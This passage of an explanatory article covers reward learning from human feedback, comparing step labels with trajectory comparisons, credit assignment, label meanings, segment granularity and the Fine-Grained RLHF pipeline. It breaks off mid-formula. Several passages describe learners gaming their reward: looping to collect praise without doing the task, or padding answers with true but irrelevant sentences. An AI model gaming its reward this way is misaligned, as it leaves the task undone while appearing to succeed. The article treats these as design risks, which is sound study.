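# Combining step-level human feedback with trajectory comparisons in reinforcement learning

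## Step labels, trajectory comparisons and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, such as the score in a video game. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a written answer or for how well a robot put a cup on a shelf, so for tasks like these people judge the behaviour, and a second model learns from their judgements to assign rewards. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

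*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten forms of human judgement, from rankings and numerical ratings to corrections and remarks in plain language. Two of them matter here. A step label is a judgement of one part of the behaviour, such as that a sentence is false or a movement was good. A trajectory comparison is a judgement of which of two whole answers, or two whole movements, is better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the trainer gives each kind of judgement, either by watching the agent work and reacting to each decision as it happens, or by watching two behaviours and picking one. The reason to use both kinds together is that they leave out different information.

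### The basic terms

An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, it runs from the arm's resting position to the moment the cup is standing on the shelf or broken. For a language model answering a question, it runs from the question to the last word of the answer. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes some action. The arm's state is the position of its joints and the cup, and its action is a small motor command. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the language model's state as the question plus the text so far, and its action as the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state, and training changes this rule.

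Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much of the work on language models treats the entire answer as a single action, so that one question and one answer make up a complete episode. This is convenient when the answer receives a single score at the end. But it provides no way to assign a label to the third sentence alone, so here an answer is a sequence of steps.

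Each step t may bring a reward r(t), often zero. The return-to-go from step t is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so early rewards count for more. Lambert notes that RLHF for language models usually omits this discount, as do the examples below. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return-to-go the policy earns from that state. Q(s, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

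Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise. With the cup in its grip above the shelf, the arm succeeds six times in ten, so the value of that state is 0.6. If opening the gripper now leads to success nine times in ten, that action has an advantage of 0.3. A sideways jerk that leads to success one time in ten has an advantage of −0.5.

### From comparisons to rewards

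The standard way of getting rewards from comparisons goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and were asked which clip was better. An average query took three to five seconds to answer, and the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A neural network, the reward model, assigned a reward to every step of a clip, and the clip's score R was the sum of those rewards. The contractors didn't label individual steps, so training adjusted the step rewards until their sums predicted the contractors' choices between clips.

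The link between sums and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like Elo ratings in chess. It assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −ln σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

The loss is 0.693 when the two clips' scores are equal, 0.127 when the preferred clip leads by 2, and 2.127 when it trails by 2. Christiano and colleagues modified the loss to count a tie as half a vote for each clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

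*VaDar* (2026) still describes rewards learned from preferences between full trajectories as the most popular data-dependent way to obtain a dense signal, meaning a reward at many points within the episode, when the true one is unavailable. Language-model pipelines mostly use a variant with the same loss, in which the reward model takes the question and the answer and returns one number for the whole answer. This variant has no step rewards, so credit assignment is left to the next stage.

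At that stage a policy-gradient method uses the rewards to change the policy gradually. The agent produces a batch of episodes and the reward model scores them. The method then computes a weight for every action in the batch, ideally the advantage, and shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to weight × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. A positive weight makes the action more likely next time, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many early RLHF systems used, estimates the advantage using a separate network that learns the value function. PPO also limits how much the policy gains from each change. Once the new policy makes an action with a positive advantage more than 1 + ε times as likely as the old policy did, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective that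 PPO maximises. This limit is needed because the batch came from the old policy and becomes a less reliable guide as the new policy moves away from it. Some simpler methods don't use a value network, and Lambert points out that every token of an answer then gets the same advantage.

### One total, many ways to share it out

Working out which tokens deserve credit for a result is a credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and defines it as distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Most real tasks take a long time and give little feedback along the way, so it is hard to tell a lucky result from a skilful one.

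Trajectory comparisons do not solve the credit assignment problem. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and each has three steps: reaching for the cup, gripping it and placing it. The reward model gives every step of B zero. It might give A's steps (2, 0, 0), crediting only the reach, or (0, 0, 2), crediting only the placing. In both cases A's total is 2 higher than B's, and the loss is −ln σ(2) = 0.127. A stranger assignment such as (5, −6, 3) gives the same loss, so training on this comparison provides no reason to prefer any of the three.

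| Step rewards for A | Total | Loss against B | Return-to-go at steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.127 | 2, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0.127 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (5, −6, 3) | 2 | 0.127 | 2, −3, 3 |

The differences in the last column cause a problem because a basic policy-gradient method weights each action by its return-to-go. With rewards (2, 0, 0), it encourages the reach and ignores the other two actions. With (0, 0, 2), it encourages all three. With (5, −6, 3), it discourages the grip, even though the person liked the trajectory.

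Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *PAWS* about advantages learned from comparisons. The loss constrains only the sum of the advantages over a segment, but the policy update then uses the values of single steps, which the model was not trained to predict. PAWS instead weights every action in a segment by the segment's total, so it does not identify which steps mattered. It beat the existing methods they tested on simulated robot manipulation and locomotion, though the preference labels came from a program with access to the true reward or something close to it, not from people. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most preference-based methods do not address credit within the trajectory. It assigns that credit using weights from expert demonstrations, which are not step judgements either.

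More comparisons rule out some reward models. Suppose that in trajectory C, the arm reaches exactly as in A and then drops the cup. A model that assigns a reward of 2 to the reach and 0 to everything else gives C the same score as A, so it is wrong if a person prefers A to C. But a model that also assigns −2 to the drop fits this preference. Rewarding the reach and subtracting that reward later gives the same totals as rewarding only at the end, so comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish the two schemes.

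*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential-based shaping and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in a function of the state to the reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If people could also compare fragments of every length, down to single transitions, the ambiguity from shaping would disappear.

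That theorem is reassuring if data is infinite and only the optimal policy matters, but Christiano and colleagues had several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task. Skalse and colleagues also point out that practical algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, and that people's errors will not exactly follow the pattern the model assumes. When data is finite and the policy is only partly trained, it makes a difference where the reward falls within the episode.

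Shorter clips make credit assignment easier because the total reward is spread over fewer steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses simulated preferences over full trajectories, attributes some of the noise in its results to the credit assignment problem and says that shorter segments would resolve it. It still used full trajectories because people do not seem to judge short segments by adding up the rewards inside them. According to earlier work that it cites, regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, predicts their choices better. For example, someone who watches two seconds of an arm moving towards a cup is probably thinking about where the arm will end up.

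Long episodes make this problem worse in language models. Zhang estimates that a single reasoning answer takes from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and that a task with many turns of tool use takes 100,000 or more. When such a task fails and gets a single score, a wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *ForkGRPO* (2026) tried to measure such errors by estimating how each segment of an answer changed the expected final reward. About 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers lowered it but would still have received positive credit. Useful segments penalized in failed answers were more common. The rewards in that work depend on the final outcome, not on human comparisons, but a single comparison score applied to a whole answer would misassign credit in the same way.

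### Every sentence true, and the answer useless

Step labels seem to solve the credit assignment problem directly. A person labels each sentence or movement, and a model learns to predict the labels using an ordinary classification loss, with one prediction per step. Each step has its own label rather than only contributing to a sum, so if the second sentence is false, the negative label applies to that sentence.

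Step labels can miss whether a trajectory as a whole achieves its goal. Suppose someone asks whether a certain phone is waterproof, and the model replies that the phone comes in four colours, has a six-inch screen and went on sale in the spring. All three statements are true, so an annotator who checks facts marks them as correct, even though they don't answer the question. If each correct sentence receives a reward of 1, this reply scores 3, while "No, it is not" scores only 1. Similarly, a robot arm can make only smooth, safe movements and still fail to lift a cup off the table.

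This is a constructed case, and a better labelling scheme would catch some of the problem, for instance by asking whether each sentence is relevant as well as true. An omission is still awkward to label because there is no sentence to attach the label to. Lambert notes a similar problem with step labels in mathematical reasoning, which record whether a step is correct but may not show whether the solution is on the right path. A person who compares the two replies about the phone avoids this difficulty and picks the short one.

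It makes sense to collect both step labels and trajectory comparisons, as the language-model pipeline Fine-Grained RLHF does with labels on spans of text and comparisons of whole answers. Skalse and colleagues provide some theoretical support by showing that when each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Their result assumes that both sources reflect the same underlying reward, which may not be true of a fact-checker's marks and a reader's preference. The marks measure truth and the preference measures something closer to usefulness, so adding them up requires deciding how much each should count.

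The step model and the comparison model also score in different units, and nothing in their training makes a point from one worth a point from the other. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score does not change it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to zero mean and constant spread partly for that reason. A step model, by contrast, might return a probability between 0 and 1 for each sentence. An answer of twenty sentences can then receive up to 20 points from its steps, but it receives only one comparison score, which could be of any size.

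A learner that maximises the total will also exploit any flaws in it. In the phone example, it can raise the total just by adding more true sentences. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that reshaping a sparse reward to make learning easier often makes it more prone to spurious correlations, so that it rewards behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. *VaDar* lists the same danger for dense rewards learned from preferences, where agents may exploit errors in the reward and leave the task undone.

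Training on both kinds of judgement therefore raises three questions: how to assign credit for a result when one signal covers the whole episode and the other covers its parts, how to put the two signals on a common scale, and how a learner could exploit their combination to collect reward without doing the task.

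## Choosing what to ask people and how finely

When a robot arm is putting a cup on a shelf, a thumbs up for one movement can mean that the movement was worth something in itself, that it was better than what the arm usually does, that it brought the cup closer to the shelf, or just that the person saw nothing wrong with it. A training program uses each meaning differently in its calculations, so whoever writes the question has to choose one before collecting labels. They also have to choose how much behaviour each label covers, which affects how much the program can learn from it.

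### Four readings of a step label

Suppose the arm holds a cup 40 cm from the shelf and earns a reward of 1 only when the cup stands on the shelf. From this position it succeeds six times in ten. This time it swings the cup sideways around a lamp to a position 30 cm from the shelf, from which it succeeds seven times in ten. A skilled operator would have lifted the cup over the lamp, which leads to success nine times in ten.

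| Reading | Question for the annotator | Label for the swing | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | What was this movement worth in itself? | 0 | Add it to later rewards to get the return-to-go |
| Advantage | Was it better than what the arm usually does here? | +0.1 | Weight the action by it directly |
| Progress | How much closer is the cup to the shelf? | +0.25 | Add it to the reward as a shaping term |
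| Error flag | Would a skilled operator have done something else? | Error | Subtract a penalty, or train a classifier of errors |

The immediate reward is zero because the cup is not on the shelf yet, so the algorithm has to learn from later rewards whether the swing helped. The advantage, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, already takes the future into account. The progress label is 0.25 because the cup covered a quarter of the distance. If the arm swings the cup back, the next label is −0.25 and the two cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The error flag marks the swing as wrong even though it improved the arm's chances.

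Progress and advantage can be equal. If the annotator measures progress by the arm's chance of success instead of by distance, the swing scores 0.1 on both, because the arm gets no reward along the way and the movement has only one possible result.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) study E-COACH, an algorithm that credits each action with all the discounted feedback that follows it. They prove that it converges under three of these readings, provided the trainer labels consistently: immediate reward, advantage, and a right-or-wrong label for whether the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind. Adding up advantages does not bias the total, because the advantages of later actions average out to zero under the current policy, but it does add noise.

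The proof for right-or-wrong labels assumes that correct behaviour receives a 1 at every step forever, but a task such as putting a cup on a shelf ends. If three correct movements finish the task, they receive a total of 2.97 with a discount factor of 0.99. An arm that alternates a correct movement with a wrong one that undoes it never finishes, and it receives about 50. Giving −1 for an error and 0 for everything else removes the incentive to avoid finishing, because no behaviour can then score higher than one without errors.

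Another way to use right-or-wrong labels is to treat them as evidence about which action is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a method of this kind called Advise, which allows for trainers' mistakes. If a trainer labels correctly with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8, the probability is 0.8 after one extra "right" label and 0.985 after three. Advise multiplies this probability by the agent's own probability of choosing the action, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Advise never adds up the labels as rewards, so the arm gains nothing by taking longer.

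### What trainers turned out to mean

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, assumes that a trainer's feedback on an action already accounts for its later consequences. Someone who scolds a dog for heading towards a road, for example, is thinking about the cars. A learner that also added up later feedback would count those consequences twice, so TAMER sets the discount factor to zero. The reinforcement learning problem then becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which TAMER trains a model to predict the feedback for each state and action by minimising the squared error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

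*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that agents which treat human feedback as a reward to accumulate often fall into loops that collect positive feedback without doing the task, a risk that grows if trainers praise more readily than they scold. An agent with a discount of zero also has no reason to set up such a loop, since it doesn't look ahead.

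Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER's signal as the value of an action under the trainer's ideal policy, while MacGlashan and colleagues describe it as a reward that the agent maximises short-sightedly. The agent behaves the same under either description, because with a discount of zero an action's value is its reward.

Live feedback also arrives late, by about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a trainer pressed the button. TAMER divides each piece of feedback among recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. If an arm acts every 0.2 seconds and all delays from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds are equally likely, TAMER splits the feedback equally among three actions. People who label recorded video or text can pause, so they don't have this problem.

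TAMER assumes that the trainer judges an action the same way whatever the learner's habits are. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every move, the trainer set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats). The experimenters had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two walks, a "bad" dog went straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest clean route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

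The first move of that third walk was identical for everyone. Trainers whose dog had been bad gave that move average feedback of 9.8, while those with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good dog −10.8. People praised or punished the same move from the same square depending on what the dog had done before. The advantage reading predicts this, and TAMER's assumption rules it out.

The feedback fits the advantage only roughly, though. A dog that repeats its usual detour does neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet trainers of these dogs gave the most negative average feedback of all, although the difference from the good dogs was not statistically significant. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 successor, allows for both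 comparisons by describing feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer desires. The dog experiment also concerned only one move in one small grid, and the experimenters told participants in advance how good their dog was, which may have encouraged them to judge it relative to that level.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, on the advantage reading. It changes the policy's parameters θ by

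Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the trainer's feedback and α is the size of the step. This is the usual policy-gradient update with the feedback in place of the estimated advantage, so COACH needs no reward model and no value network. They used it to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours.

An advantage label goes out of date as the learner improves. Once the arm has learnt to lift the cup over the lamp, it succeeds nine times in ten from that position. If its behaviour is otherwise unchanged, the sideways swing now has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, down from +0.1. A live trainer adjusts without thinking about it, first praising the swing and later discouraging it, but a step model trained on the old labels will keep rewarding it. Feedback that does change can also cause trouble. Trainers tend to praise a good action less once the learner does it reliably, and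 MacGlashan and colleagues give an example in which TAMER treats the fading praise as a lower rating of the action and unlearns it.

Pipelines that store labels and train a step model on them are therefore safer with immediate rewards or error flags, whose meaning doesn't depend on the current policy. Shuffling episodes from different stages of training should also help, by keeping annotators from learning what the learner usually does.

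Instructions can also change what a trainer's silence means, as Zhang and colleagues report from an experiment in which trainers were told that silence would count either as approval or as disapproval. Without any instruction, some trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others punish wrong actions and ignore correct ones. Unless the interface asks for an explicit answer, an unmarked sentence or movement can therefore mean "fine", "bad" or "I wasn't looking".

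### What a comparison measures

Comparisons are similarly ambiguous. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger sum. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares this assumption with two alternatives. In the formulas below, V\* and Q\* are the values of states and actions under an optimal policy.

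- Summed reward: Σ r(t)
- Regret: Σ [V\*(s(t)) − Q\*(s(t), a(t))], the amount by which each decision fell short of the best one
- Change in expected return: Σ r(t) + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

The test task is a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. For a vehicle eight moves from the destination, V\* is 50 − 8 = 42. In clip A, this vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

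| | Summed reward | V\* at the end | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (coin) | −2 | 39 | −5 | 5 |
| Clip B (towards the destination) | −3 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who adds up rewards prefers A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, while someone who judges by regret prefers it with probability σ(−5) = 0.007. In a deterministic task, regret and change in expected return are equal except for sign, but they differ when luck affects the outcome. For example, winning the lottery brings a large gain in expected return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

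Earlier work found that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can be led to follow a chosen model. They taught participants a game's scoring, then asked them to compare paths. When the screen showed each path's summed reward or its regret, people's choices followed the displayed number more closely, with about 40 people per condition. Training people to calculate the number themselves also worked, with ten people per condition. When participants learnt the method in one game and applied it in another, training on summed reward still worked, but training on regret didn't produce a significant shift. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret takes more effort to calculate. Even without training, people's choices matched regret more closely than the trained group's choices ever matched summed reward.

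The simplest intervention was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the game without chance. In a version with random tunnels, a question aimed at change in expected return unintentionally moved choices significantly towards regret. These are weak tests because each condition had only nine or ten participants, and the participants knew the true scoring, which real annotators do not. Still, the results suggest that people judge decisions by default and that a line of instruction shifts this only a little.

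If people judge by change in expected return but the reward model assumes that they add up rewards, a flexible model with plenty of data will still learn a reward with the same optimal policies. This is because the formulas for summed reward and change in expected return differ by V\*(last state) − V\*(first state), which is a potential-based shaping term, so the model learns a shaped version of the true reward. Its step rewards will look like advantages, however, so they can't be read as immediate rewards or added to immediate-reward labels without some thought. Learning is also harder with little data, because the model has to learn how promising every state is.

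Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model pipelines treat an answer as a single decision, in which case the competing models give the same predictions. The predictions differ when the language model takes many turns, for example when it calls tools.

### How much behaviour one label should cover

The next choice is granularity. One label per episode is cheap but vague, and one per step is precise but expensive. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse everything in between. They cut an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length, and the learner gets one piece of feedback at the end of each segment. Every step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max. The feedback comes in two types:

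- Binary: a thumbs up with probability σ(R), where R is the sum of the hidden rewards in the segment, and otherwise a thumbs down.
- Sum: the number R itself, plus random noise from each step.

Regret here is the total reward the learner misses over K training episodes, compared with an optimal policy. It is measured over the whole course of training rather than for a single clip.

With binary feedback, their upper bound on the missed reward contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size in the worst case. This happens because σ is steep near zero and flat far from it. Suppose an episode has 24 steps with rewards of at most 1, and compare a perfect episode worth 24 with a slightly worse one worth 20. Both get a thumbs up practically every time, so a learner can't tell them apart from one label per episode. If each episode is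 cut into 12 segments, the perfect one earns 2 per segment and the other averages about 1.67, which gives them an 88% and 84% chance of a thumbs up. A learner can detect this small difference with enough labels.

For H = 24 and r_max = 1, the factor is exp(12/m). The lower bound also grows with √m, so the last column of the table shows √m · exp(12/m).

| Segments m | Steps per segment | exp(12/m) | exp(12/m) × √m |
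|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | about 163,000 | about 163,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 403 | 571 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. Going from 12 segments to 24 doubles the number of labels per episode but lowers the last column by only 14%. If labels are scarcer than episodes, it can even increase the missed reward. With a fixed number of labels, finer cutting means fewer labelled episodes, and the average reward missed per episode varies as exp(12/m) × m, where m is the number of segments. This product is 44 for 6 segments, 33 for 12 and 40 for 24. These figures treat a worst-case bound as exact, so they are a rough guide at best.

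Splitting an episode into segments hardly helps with sum feedback. The bound grows with √(HK) and depends on the number of segments, m, only through a logarithm. More segments give more numbers, but each number covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel because the learner only needs to estimate the reward of whole episodes. In simulations by Du and colleagues, with 100-step episodes and between 1 and 100 segments, missed reward fell steeply as m increased under binary feedback but stayed almost level under sum feedback. The simulated feedback followed their formulas exactly, so these runs check the mathematics but don't show whether the result holds for human annotators.

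*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to larger tasks. Du and colleagues estimated a separate reward for every combination of state and action, which is impractical when there are millions of states. The extension describes each combination by d known features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The results follow the same pattern as before. The lower bound is proportional to exp(H·r_max / 2m) · d√(Km) with binary feedback and to d√(HK), which does not depend on m, with sum feedback.

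The conditions on the binary lower bound affect how to interpret the figure of 163,000. With one label per 24-step episode, r_max = 1 and only two features, the theorem applies only after about four billion episodes, which would require more human labels than anyone collects. In practice, the figure means that a learner given one saturated thumbs up per episode learns almost nothing from it within any realistic budget. With 12 segments, the condition on the number of episodes is trivially met.

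Liu and colleagues also ask whether segments should be equally long. In their bound for binary feedback, a segment of ℓ steps contributes roughly exp(ℓ·r_max), so one long segment can outweigh all the others. The bound includes the square root of the sum of these contributions. With r_max = 1, that square root is about 40 when 24 steps are cut into four segments of 6, and about 1,800 when they are cut into three segments of 3 and one of 15. Equal segments therefore minimise the bound, although the researchers leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from unequal ones.

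Their experiments show the same trend in a much milder setting than the worked figures. They simulated a task with 30 states, 6 actions and 24 steps, and set r_max to 0.1. At that value, the exponential factor is only 3.3 for a single segment, and the lower bound does not apply because it requires r_max to be at least 0.5. Missed reward still fell substantially as the number of binary labels rose. With sum feedback, it varied only mildly, both in this task and in a smaller two-state task where the learner knew in advance how actions change the state. Equal segments did best in the tests with four and six segments, and results generally worsened as the lengths became more uneven.

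All of this theory concerns absolute labels, where a person judges one segment on its own. A pairwise comparison depends on the difference between two scores, so it saturates when one episode is far better than the other, but not necessarily when both are excellent. With totals of 24 and 23, for example, the better episode wins 73% of the time. This is a reason to pair episodes of similar quality, but the segment-feedback bounds don't establish how long the compared clips should be.

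Step labels may not always be worth the effort of collecting them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare process supervision, where the learner receives a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where it receives only the total. They prove that learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, up to a factor that is polynomial in the length of the episode. Their main assumption is that the existing data cover the states and actions that a good policy would visit. This agrees with the finding on sum feedback and has the same limitation, since people rarely report an accurate total. The polynomial factor can also be large. Even a quadratic factor is 576 for a 24-step episode.

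### A procedure for choosing the unit

The segment theory assumes that people can judge a single motor command as reliably as a complete grip, and with the same effort. In practice, the choice of segment length has to start with the fault that the labels are supposed to catch, and then requires testing how reliably and easily people can judge segments of that length.

1. **Find the smallest unit that contains the whole fault.** A false claim fits in a sentence and a collision in a second of video. A wrong tool call needs the turn it belongs to and usually the turn before. A missing answer or a muddled order isn't located in any one part, so it calls for a comparison of whole episodes.

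2. **Write the question for one reading.** "Is this sentence false?" asks for an error flag, and "Did this bring the cup closer to the shelf?" asks for progress. "Was this good?" leaves the annotator to choose, and different annotators will choose differently. Every unit should need an explicit answer, so that silence never has to be interpreted.

3. **Run a pilot with two or three unit sizes.** At least two people should label the same episodes independently, as the makers of the QA-Feedback dataset had annotators do for text spans. Record how often they agree and how long each label takes.

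4. **Compare information per second.** If two annotators make independent mistakes and the two labels are about equally common, an agreement rate of a makes one label worth roughly 2a − 1 perfect ones. Suppose people agree on 58% of single motor commands and take 5 seconds over each, and agree on 82% of complete movements and take 12 seconds. The commands yield 0.16 / 5 = 0.032 per second and the movements 0.64 / 12 = 0.053, so the larger unit wins despite taking more than twice as long. For rare faults, use a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, because two people who mark everything as fine will agree almost perfectly.

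5. **Look for saturated labels.** If nearly every segment in the pilot gets a thumbs up, cut some of the episodes more finely and label them again. If faults now appear, the original segments were too long. If they don't, the behaviour may simply be good by this standard, and comparisons between episodes will probably teach the learner more.

The same pilot should also test comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that comparisons require far fewer judgements than step-by-step feedback, but that watching two episodes and choosing between them can take more time and effort per judgement. If a pilot shows that people compare whole answers quickly but disagree about individual sentences, most of the budget should be spent on comparisons. Sentence labels should then be reserved for faults that a reader of the whole answer would miss, such as false claims.

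## A language-model pipeline with span labels and comparisons

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, which scores a language model's answer for relevance up to several times per sentence, for factual accuracy once per sentence and for completeness once at the end. They also asked the same group of annotators to compare whole answers, so they collected both step labels and trajectory comparisons. However, they used the two kinds of feedback to train separate policies and never trained one policy on both.

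### How annotators marked the answers

The QA-Feedback dataset has 3,853 training questions, 500 development questions and 948 test questions. They come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need a few sentences of explanation. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that the answer should draw on. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a language model from Google, on 1,000 of the training questions and human-written answers to them. This initial model then wrote one answer to each remaining training question and each development question, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the faults in these answers.

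The workers looked for three kinds of fault:

- text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- facts that the passages contradict or don't support
- information that the passages contain and the answer leaves out

They highlighted a span of text for the first two. For the third, they marked the passage sentences that contained the missing information. They also rewrote each answer to correct everything they had marked.

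Workers could assign each span only one kind of fault. They checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a false statement that was also irrelevant counted only as irrelevant. Of the marked spans, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 24% had factual errors. Workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete.

Two workers who independently marked the same 300 answers rarely agreed on exactly where a faulty span began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a given stretch of text contained a fault. Wu and colleagues therefore used the sub-sentence, a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons, as the unit for relevance and the whole sentence as the unit for facts. The workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance and 92% of sentences for facts. They agreed 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete, but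 two people who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would already agree 62.5% of the time.

For the comparisons, the initial model wrote four answers to each question, and workers judged all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. This took about 6 minutes per question, the same as marking faults in one answer and correcting it. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Workers could see a reference answer written by a person both when comparing answers and when marking faults, which probably made them faster.

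### Three reward models

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, one for each kind of fault, and a fourth as a baseline, trained on the overall preferences. All four are versions of Longformer, a network that can process long texts.

| Reward model | Unit | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | 7,379 faulty and 8,059 clean | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Sentence | 1,600 faulty and 3,411 clean | 77.8% |
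| Completeness | Whole answer | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | Whole answer | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% |

The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that return +1 for a segment they predict is clean and −1 for one they predict is faulty. The relevance model reads only the question and the answer, while the factuality model also reads the passages. If the development set has the same mix of labels as the training set, a classifier that labeled every segment clean would be right about 52% of the time on relevance and 68% on factuality. Both models are only slightly more accurate than that.

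The relevance model made most of its mistakes on background information, which people sometimes accept as useful and sometimes reject as a digression. The factuality model often made mistakes on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them.

Wu and colleagues didn't train the factuality model on sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, because nobody had checked the facts in them. During policy training, however, the relevance and factuality models both score every sentence. An irrelevant sentence can therefore lose reward twice, and its factuality score is an extrapolation because the factuality model wasn't trained on sentences of that kind.

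The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and learns from pairs of answers using the Bradley–Terry loss. Wu and colleagues derived these pairs from the workers' corrections rather than having people compare answers. They matched each sub-sentence of a corrected answer to the passage sentence with the most similar wording, which gave a list of passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on. They then sampled four new answers from the initial model, made the same kind of list for each, and ranked the answers by how well their lists matched the corrected answer's list. The matching seems reliable, since a manual check of 50 matches found over 90% correct.

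The overall preference model was 57.2% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and the completeness model was 70.9% accurate. Wu and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective than judgements of one fault. They also found that annotators agreed less on overall preferences than on any single kind of fault. The two accuracies are hard to compare, though, because the development pairs for completeness may have come from the same matching procedure as the training pairs. If so, the completeness model only had to predict the output of a fixed rule, which is easier than predicting how a person will weigh several faults against each other.

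### The combined reward

The reward for each token in Fine-Grained RLHF is

r(t) = Σ_k Σ_j [t = T(k, j)] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · ln( π(a | s) / π_init(a | s) )

The first part adds up the scores from the reward models:
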